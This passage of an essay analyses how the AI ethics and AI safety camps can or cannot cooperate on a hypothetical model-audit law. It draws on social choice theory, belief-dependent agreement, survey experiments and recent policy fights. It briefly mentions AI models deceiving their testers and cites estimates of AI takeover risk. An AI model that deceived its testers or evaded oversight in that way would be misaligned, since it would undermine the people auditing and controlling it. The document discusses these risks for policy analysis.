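The commissioners support the requirement by two votes to one, but they reject each reason for it by the same margin. The majority positions are inconsistent when taken together, even though each of the three commissioners holds consistent views.

List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, gives a starker version. Three legislators all vote to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. The policy passes unanimously, but each reason would lose if they voted on it. If they voted on the reasons first and then worked out what follows, they would not protect the habitat.

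This can easily happen. Suppose that 40% of a large group accept each of two reasons, and that accepting one has no bearing on accepting the other. Then 64% accept at least one reason, so the policy passes even though 60% reject each reason. List calculates that, with two independent reasons, this outcome becomes almost certain in a large enough group whenever support for each reason is between about 29% and 50%. The AI camps may be even more prone to it, because people who accept one camp's reason are probably less likely than others to accept the other camp's. The problem disappears if a majority accepts either reason.

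A legislature can pass a statute despite this clash because its members don't have to agree on why, but a regulator usually has to state its reasons. American courts will uphold an agency's rule only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the rule, and a company that objects to audits can challenge those grounds in court. If the commission cites only discrimination or only catastrophe, two of its three members reject its explanation. If it cites both, it relies on two claims that would each have lost a vote.

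The commission will also have trouble when companies ask for exemptions. Suppose one company's model screens tenants but is far too weak to cause a catastrophe. B sees no reason to audit it and C never favors an audit, so they outvote A and exempt it. Another company's powerful model writes code but makes no decisions about housing or jobs, so A and C vote to exempt it. If this continues, the commission will require audits only for models that pose both dangers, although A and B each wanted much wider coverage.

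List shows that no voting procedure avoids the problem completely. A group that decides on reasons as well as policies can't follow the majority on every question, let its members hold any consistent combination of opinions, and still be sure of reaching consistent conclusions. The group can avoid this by leaving the reasons off the agenda, which List associates with Sunstein's idea. It can also discuss the reasons until opinions move closer together, but people usually make an incompletely theorized agreement because they don't expect such discussion to work.

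A low-level principle gives the commission part of the justification it needs. A and B can both accept that a company should not be the only judge of its own product, so that reason has a two-to-one majority and they can state it in the rule. The commission can cite it when a court asks why audits are needed at all, but it is much less useful when a company asks why the auditor must spend three months looking for deception, or why its own model isn't exempt.

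### When supporters are betting against each other

A and B could both be right, since AI might cause discrimination now and a catastrophe later. Other agreements exist only because the supporters hold beliefs that cannot all be true. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) calls agreement on a choice for different reasons "spurious unanimity". The term is most useful for the narrower case where the supporters' beliefs are incompatible, as they are in the paper's main example.

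A poor country with old traditions might build a bridge to a fast-growing, Westernised neighbour, with an international organisation paying for it. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect the neighbour's goods and people to sweep away the old way of life, which they would welcome. The rest treasure that way of life and want the bridge because they expect only a little more trade. Everybody is in favour, but at least one group is mistaken about what the bridge will do. Mongin argued that the organisation should not treat this unanimity as a reason to build, though it isn't a reason to refuse either.

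Support for the audit law could rest on a similar mistake. Suppose the auditors will have time to pursue only one of two risks, discrimination or deception, and the law doesn't say which. The law costs each camp 6 units of money and effort. Catching a risk is worth 10 units to the camp that worries about it and nothing to the other. Each camp expects the evidence to favor its own concern, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the auditors will catch the risk it worries about. Each therefore expects to gain 10 × 0.8 − 6 = 2 units, so both support the law.

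If the camps instead shared one estimate, p, of the chance that the auditors will catch discrimination rather than deception, the ethics camp would expect to gain 10p − 6 and the safety camp 10(1 − p) − 6. These add up to −2 whatever p is, because together the camps pay 12 for something worth 10. At least one camp must therefore expect to lose. Both can expect to gain from the law only because their estimates differ, and each thinks the other is probably wasting its money.

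If each camp instead gives up 4 under the law, the two gains add up to 2, and both camps gain whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.6. The camps still disagree about what the auditors will find, but the case for the law no longer depends on that disagreement.

### The shared-belief test and its critics

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) proposed a test for trades between people with different beliefs. A trade passes if everyone involved wants it and there is some single belief under which they would all still want it.

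Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a bet on the price of oil. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one third, and each stakes a dollar. Both expect to profit, but at most one of them could if they agreed on the probability. By contrast, if one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, they can swap fruit and both be better off because, as Gilboa and colleagues write, "tastes cannot be wrong".

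Most of the incompletely theorized agreements that Sunstein praised would pass, because the supporters' reasons can all be true, as with the rare plant. The audit law could pass too if the auditors had time to look for both discrimination and deception. With a cost of 6, the audit law fails because the auditors can catch only one risk and neither camp cares about the other's. If each camp valued catching the other's risk at 3 instead of nothing, a shared estimate of 50% would give each an expected gain of 5 + 1.5 − 6 = 0.5, and the law would pass.

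Mongin considered a much stricter rule, under which an observer should defer to a unanimous preference only if people agree both on how likely the outcomes are and on how good they are. Hardly any agreement between the AI camps would meet it. He reasoned that an observer who knows only people's preferences and their reasons can't choose between conflicting reasons. His argument is persuasive in the bridge example, but people's reasons can differ without conflicting, as they do in the plant example. Mongin was also criticising a principle that economists use to judge what is good for a society, and he doubted that spurious unanimity was serious enough to discredit democratic decisions.

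Gilboa and colleagues accept that the shared-belief test is useless on two views of probability. If scientists can measure the probabilities, people who disagree should look up the answer. If probabilities are only a mathematical way of describing someone's choices, they can't be mistaken, and Ann and Bill's bet is no different from a swap of fruit. Gilboa and colleagues think many important questions fall in between, such as whether a war will break out in the Middle East next year. Forecasts about AI seem to be like this. Nobody can calculate when machines will outperform people at most work, but forecasters whose dates are decades apart can't all be right.

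A more serious objection is that Gilboa and colleagues designed the test for voluntary exchanges, and they note that a country choosing an economic policy or deciding whether to use nuclear power has to decide for everyone at once. Calling off Ann and Bill's bet affects nobody else, but dropping the audit law would leave tenants and everyone else living with unaudited models. The law might be worth far more to them than the 12 it costs the two camps. A failed test therefore shows that the camps' unanimity is poor evidence for the law and that one camp may regret the campaign, but not that the law is bad.

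The test may also be too easy to pass. When the law costs 4, both camps gain if p is around one half, but the ethics camp puts p at 0.8 and the safety camp puts it at 0.2. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) suggests a stricter test, in which each party must also think that the others will gain. It describes an investor who funds an entrepreneur's company although he gives it only a 30% chance of success. He expects to profit at those odds, but he would tell his own daughter not to spend three years of her life on it.

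The audit law with a cost of 4 fails the stricter test. By the ethics camp's estimate, the safety camp should expect 10 × 0.2 − 4 = −2, and the safety camp estimates the same for the ethics camp. The law would pass the test only if it cost each camp less than 2. The test is too strict as a condition for working together, because Stix and Maas's proposal is meant for people who think their partners have the wrong priorities. It is still useful for each camp to ask whether it expects its partner to lose from the campaign, though a camp that does has reasons both to say so and to keep quiet.

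Splitting a law into parts can also hide the problem. Gayer and colleagues prove that two changes can each pass the shared-belief test while their combined effect fails it. Suppose one bill requires audits for discrimination and another requires audits for deception. The ethics camp gives up 7 for the discrimination bill, including a concession worth 1 to the safety camp. The ethics camp expects to gain 10 × 0.8 − 7 = 1, the safety camp gains 1 for certain, and both would gain under any shared p above 0.7. The deception bill reverses the camps' roles, and both would gain under any shared p below 0.3. If both bills pass, each camp gives up 7 and receives 1, so it gives up a net 6. The two bills together therefore amount to the earlier law, which no shared belief can justify.

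### What the supporters haven't told each other

Even people who agree on the probabilities can reach the same wrong conclusion if they haven't compared what they know. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn that contains very few white ones, without seeing the other's draw. Both draw white. An observer asks each privately whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Each answers "odd", reasoning that the other person almost certainly drew black. The observer, who knows how the game works, can infer from the two answers that both balls are white, so the number is even. The players would have realised this too if they had heard each other's answers.

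The camps could make the same mistake about a bill. The lawyer may know that landlords have found a way around it, and the researcher may know that auditors won't get access to the models' internal workings. Each supports the bill because they think it would work despite the one weakness they know about, but it would fail with both. They are less likely to discover this if they can agree without explaining their reasons.

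If the camps talked, they could stop betting against each other by writing into the law how auditors divide their time. Suppose each risk gets half the time, and each camp values half an audit of its own risk at 5. If each camp has to give up 4 to get the law, both gain 1 for certain, whatever they believe, and the law meets even the stricter test. If each has to give up 6, both lose 1, and they know before they start that the campaign isn't worth it.

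However, neither camp has much reason to propose this clause. If the law costs 4 and doesn't specify how the auditors should spend their time, each camp expects to gain 10 × 0.8 − 4 = 4, compared with 1 if the clause is included. Both would rather leave the wording vague and count on persuading the auditors later.

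## Why some advocates refuse to cooperate

Dividing the auditors' time in advance works only if both camps will negotiate. Some advocates won't, and in one well-known case they refused even though they agreed with part of what the other side wanted.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models. Four of its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded with a statement. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic. They had proposed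 some of these in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations and steered people towards imaginary dangers.

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls on regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also objects that the institute's supporters benefit from the letter's account of AI, and says that ignoring present harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

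Both sides wanted watermarks, so they could have reached an incompletely theorized agreement on them. The pause letter made this difficult by tying the policy to a high-level theory of what is most dangerous. A letter about watermarks alone might have avoided the problem, or the two sides could have written separately. Gebru's institute later signed the May 2025 letter against preemption alongside groups that campaign for rules on advanced AI, so her objection to the pause letter did not rule out every joint campaign.

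### Does talk of catastrophe divert attention?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, collected some hostile responses. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, suggested that the statement was really meant to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act.

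*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. They can, but this doesn't fully answer Riedl, because a funder who cares about both may have money for only one.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms. In 2024 they ran three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

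In the first and third experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Headlines about catastrophe raised the rating for catastrophic outcomes by 0.28 and 0.25 points, respectively, on a five-point scale. These headlines did not lower the rating for immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

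In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post sympathetic to the safety camp, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. The participants saw a few headlines once and could rate both dangers as serious without giving anything up, whereas an editor with one front page has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi have made it less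 plausible that ordinary readers can worry about only one danger at a time, but they did not test Riedl's claim.

If attention is scarce, that can also be a reason to cooperate, because the civil rights lawyer and the safety researcher can present both dangers at one hearing on the audit law.

### How far apart the researchers are

The safety and ethics camps are somewhat further apart in co-authorship than chance would make them, as one might expect given their mutual distrust. Roytburg and Miller, who found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, also traced chains of co-authors between the camps. If A wrote a paper with B, and B wrote another with C, then A is two steps from C. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. When the researchers shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was 21.5%.

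Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that the connection is fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the camps. But the figure was still 52.9% when the camp labels were shuffled, because people with many collaborators lie on many chains in any network. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the figure to zero with both the real and the shuffled labels. The fragility mostly reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general, so it is weak evidence of a special problem between the camps.

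Co-authorship also can't show why two people haven't worked together. They may dislike each other's politics, or study different problems and attend different conferences. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their data come from conference papers, which can't show whether grants to one camp reduce grants to the other, or how legislators divide their time. A lawyer and a safety researcher can also support the same bill without having written a paper together.

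### Power and ideology

Some ethics advocates would refuse to cooperate even if attention were unlimited. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They argue that the values behind this ambition are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the people pursuing it still hold many of the same discriminatory attitudes, centralise power, and use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

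If they are right, the lawyer would be joining one part of a movement in order to restrain another. But an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true or what its current supporters believe. A safety researcher can worry that a model will deceive its testers without holding any view about improving the human species. A legislator also learns little from the historical argument about whether a particular bill is good.

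The argument about power is harder to answer, because an incompletely theorized agreement lets people set aside their partners' reasons but doesn't stop those partners from gaining influence through it. If the joint campaign succeeds, the safety researcher's organisation becomes more influential and may use that influence against the lawyer on the next bill.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of *Artificial Power* by Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), focuses mainly on who profits from warnings of existential risk. It argues that these warnings make flawed products look all-powerful, which attracts customers and encourages an arms race with China. The warnings also narrow the debate to whether AI should go faster or slower, which leaves little place for a nurse who wants a say in how her hospital uses AI.

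The chapter relies partly on a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The survey has become weaker evidence as models have improved. But the claim about profit doesn't depend on it, because a company can exploit fear of a danger just as easily when the danger is real.

The institute still held this general position in late 2026. AI Now Institute's *Press Archives* report that in October Kate Brennan urged other experts to discuss real harms instead of abstract risk. In November Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommended the rigorous methods already used in risk assessment. The institute is also building a different coalition. In October it co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York, with speakers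 including the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and the writer Naomi Klein.

Yet AI Now accepts the low-level principle behind the audit law. The institute's Alli Finn said of a proposed climate pledge that let its signatories decide what steps to take, "We can't trust them to grade their own homework." The institute also signed the November 2025 letter against preemption alongside members of the safety camp, although it rejects their account of the danger.

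*We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the objection about power to argue for an alliance. It argues that the different harms people fear come mainly from the same few companies, so the companies' opponents should work together. The post calls for a broader coalition than Stix and Maas proposed. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* also treats the concentration of power as common ground for people whose reasons don't fully overlap.

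This reply works when the safety advocate is willing to oppose the AI companies. But some safety researchers work for those companies, and others hope that a careful company will develop advanced AI before a careless one does. An ethics advocate therefore has good reason to ask whether a potential partner would oppose the companies.

### When the modest measure is the problem

In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, makes an objection that applies directly to the audit law. He draws on political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. In the 1940s, the Truman administration presented the protection of Black Americans from white mobs as a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence look legitimate. Reformers ended up improving police procedure, and the changes helped fill America's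 prisons.

Chen fears that AI campaigners will repeat this mistake. If they unite behind "AI safety", they may win routine audits and risk assessments while companies keep collecting data and weakening workers. He doesn't oppose making AI safer, but he thinks people who care about present harms should reject the shared label.

Suppose the lawyer believes landlords should not use AI to screen tenants at all. Once an auditor has approved a model, a landlord can say the law has already dealt with her complaint. She could ask for a clause that stops companies from using a successful audit as a defence in court. Audits might also give her evidence of discrimination that she couldn't get otherwise. But if she still thought audits would do more to protect the practice than to end it, she would have no reason of her own to support the law.

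Chen's argument has less force against campaigns to block a bill. For example, Data & Society signed the May 2025 letter against preemption. The letter defended state laws without creating any new procedures for companies to follow.

### Safety advocates who want more

Some people in the safety camp also think that audits and similar measures are too weak. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* warns about token gestures that make companies and governments look responsible. It argues that gradual coalition-building is unlikely to be enough, and that the safety camp should plan for when a disaster, or perhaps mass unemployment, suddenly makes stronger action possible.

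*The current bottleneck is political will* cites tentative estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies make roughly today's effort, with perhaps ten people at each company trying to implement safety measures, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement that slowed AI development. He has since estimated a smaller reduction.

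On estimates like these, a modest law could do harm if it made a strong agreement less likely. Suppose the agreement has a 20% chance of happening. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 7% = 37.4%. Suppose also that, if there is no agreement, the audit law reduces the risk from 45% to 43%. If the law doesn't affect the chance of an agreement, the overall risk falls to 35.8%. But if legislators feel that they have dealt with AI, and the chance of an agreement drops to 15%, the risk is 37.6%, slightly higher than with no law. If the law instead raises that chance to 25%, the risk falls to 34%.

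The case for the law therefore depends heavily on whether small successes use up political will or build it. Treaties offer examples of both. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground nuclear tests, but fallout declined and public protest faded. Governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. But in 1987 the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main gases that destroy ozone, and three years later governments agreed to phase those gases out.

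The 1963 treaty removed the part of the problem that people noticed most. After countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, however, scientists kept publishing evidence that the ozone layer was still in danger. An audit law might work more like the Protocol if auditors had to publish what they found, including dangers they had no power to stop. If the results stayed secret, legislators could easily assume that the problem was under control.

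An article in Lawfare supports the more hopeful view, arguing that many of the rules needed to address present harms are also first steps towards regulating advanced systems, since both require oversight from design through deployment. A safety advocate who expects an AI takeover within three years might agree but still think there is too little time for a gradual approach.

### The price of broad alliances

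In September 2025 Anton Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular campaign would probably drift away from the safety camp's concerns. Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that most public support for regulating AI comes from other motives, such as worry about jobs and the environment or dislike of technology companies. A mass movement would have to appeal to those motives. Safety experts also need to change their demands as the technology changes. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would now be making an unworkable demand, and its members might see a new demand as a betrayal.

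Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and point to the number of deaths to explain why. Leicht thinks AI safety has no comparable measure, so its leaders would struggle to justify a change of policy, and more familiar causes would take over. He compares this with the Brexit campaign, which united people behind one policy for very different reasons but could not transfer their support to another.

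The comparison fairly describes an incompletely theorized agreement, including its main limit. It is a reason to doubt that such an agreement will become a lasting movement, but not a reason to refuse one for a particular bill. Leicht prefers narrow groups that each speak for one constituency. He praises Encode, which made progress by using its identity as a youth organisation to support laws against sexual images of children.

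Leicht later criticized a coalition that stayed together. In summer 2026 he wrote in *The Flood* that safety groups had joined an "almost impossibly broad" alliance against preemption and that this was now hurting them. In his view, the June draft by Trahan and Obernolte offered real gains for safety, but the alliance included child safety groups and trade unions that would never accept limits on state laws in return. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that, according to Leicht, attacked preemption without mentioning the draft's safety rules. He feared this would discourage other politicians from proposing compromises, though he accepted that the draft would probably have failed anyway.

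Events since then have mostly favoured the groups he criticised, which had bet that waiting would bring better terms. The terms on state laws improved in July and again by December, though the Democrats' midterm victory explains part of the later improvement. None of the bills has passed. Still, the alliance doesn't seem to have kept the safety camp from getting a favourable deal in June.

Leicht takes seriously the argument that the safety camp has little choice, because no Democrat can build a majority against unions and child safety groups. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health. Transformer's *The AI safety movement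 needs normies* criticises the safety camp for raising the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn people's fear into political action.

A safety group could follow this advice by borrowing the ethics camp's messages without sharing its concerns. That might work for one bill, but it would confirm the suspicion that safety advocates care about present harms only when doing so helps them. It would also make the group a less reliable partner, since it would have no reason of its own to defend the bill's provisions on present harms if an opponent offered a deal to drop them.

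### Settling the disagreement instead

Sætra and Danaher would rather have the camps discuss their disagreement than set it aside. They recommend the methods companies use to manage risk. The camps would place each danger on a grid according to its likelihood and impact. Extinction might be unlikely but enormous in impact, while discrimination might be almost certain but less harmful. The camps could then choose to tolerate each danger, reduce it, transfer it to someone else (for instance, through insurance) or end the activity that causes it. People could acknowledge the risk of extinction, for example, and still decide to tolerate it for now.

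The grid would help two people who had been misunderstanding each other, but it can't settle how to compare a small chance of extinction with near-certain discrimination, because that depends partly on their values. Sætra and Danaher also recognise that some people see trying to measure risks objectively as political. They cite Bender, who said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and they doubt that she, Gebru or Torres would fill in a grid.

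For such critics, Sætra and Danaher draw on Stix and Maas and see a "perhaps slim" possibility of a politically convenient détente on a few subjects, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI. They prefer to resolve the dispute, but they think an agreement without shared reasons might still be possible where their own method would fail.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that researchers start instead with technical and social problems that both fields already study, an approach they call "critical bridging". The camps wouldn't need to agree on a ranking of risks first. The shared work could give them better evidence about what audits can detect, but it would do little to persuade someone who objects to the other camp's influence.

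The Lawfare article goes further than Sætra and Danaher in demanding shared reasons. It argues that serious AI regulation is unlikely to gain political momentum if its supporters can't agree on why AI is dangerous. The 2025 campaign against preemption won without such agreement, but it only had to block a proposal, so the article could still be right about what it takes to pass a law.

### Whose goals conflict

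One way to judge a refusal is to ask whether the person would support the same policy if her own side had proposed it. The critics of the pause letter had already proposed watermarks, so on that point they objected only to the letter's wording. Chen might oppose an "AI safety" law built around audits no matter who wrote it, and so might a safety advocate who believes the law would make an international agreement less likely. Better wording can't win their support unless it changes what the law does.

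Stix and Maas assumed that the two camps want outcomes that are at least compatible, but this depends on which members' goals are compared. Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on artificial general intelligence and build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. A safety advocate who wants to prohibit superintelligence could support much of that, even if he finds their history of his movement insulting. A safety researcher who wants a careful company to build superintelligence first could not support much of it. He may agree with Gebru and Torres about near-term audits more than the prohibitionist does, but he wants the audits so that the company can go ahead.
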